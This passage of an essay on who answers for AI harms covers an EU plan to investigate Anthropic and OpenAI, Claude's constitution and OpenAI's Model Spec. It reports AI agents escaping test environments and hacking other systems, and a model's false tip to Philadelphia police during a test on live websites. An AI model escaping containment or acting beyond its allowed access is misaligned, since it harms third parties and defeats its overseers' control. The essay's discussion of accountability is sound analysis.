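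Regulators, too, direct their demands at companies. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and nobody has proposed fining the agents. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, but that argument is also about what the companies were allowed to do.

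### Developers' own documents

Developers increasingly describe their models as if the models had responsibilities. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to own its mistakes and learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. It also wants Claude to consider how responsible it would be for a possible harm, and to hold itself to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is instructed to do.

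In Claude's constitution, Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude and accepts full responsibility for its own actions. It evidently sees no conflict between a responsible model and a responsible company, and there need not be one. But the company wrote the constitution and can revise it, and someone harmed by Claude would have a much better chance of redress through a negligence claim than by citing the document. In practice, Anthropic's accountability can be judged by whether it explains its own decisions when something goes wrong. After the false tip in Philadelphia, for example, it owed the police an explanation of both what the model did and why the test ran on live websites.

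On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets firm boundaries and keeps the models under human oversight, but it also expects them to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

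A description of good behaviour makes some excuses harder for a company to use, although it does not make the company answerable for bad behaviour. If a model does harm by breaking the Model Spec, OpenAI has to explain why its training and tests failed to prevent this, and if the model was following the Model Spec, OpenAI has to defend what it wrote. The more a company leaves to its models' judgement, the more often it will be able to say truthfully that the model decided, but it will then have to explain why it handed over the decision.
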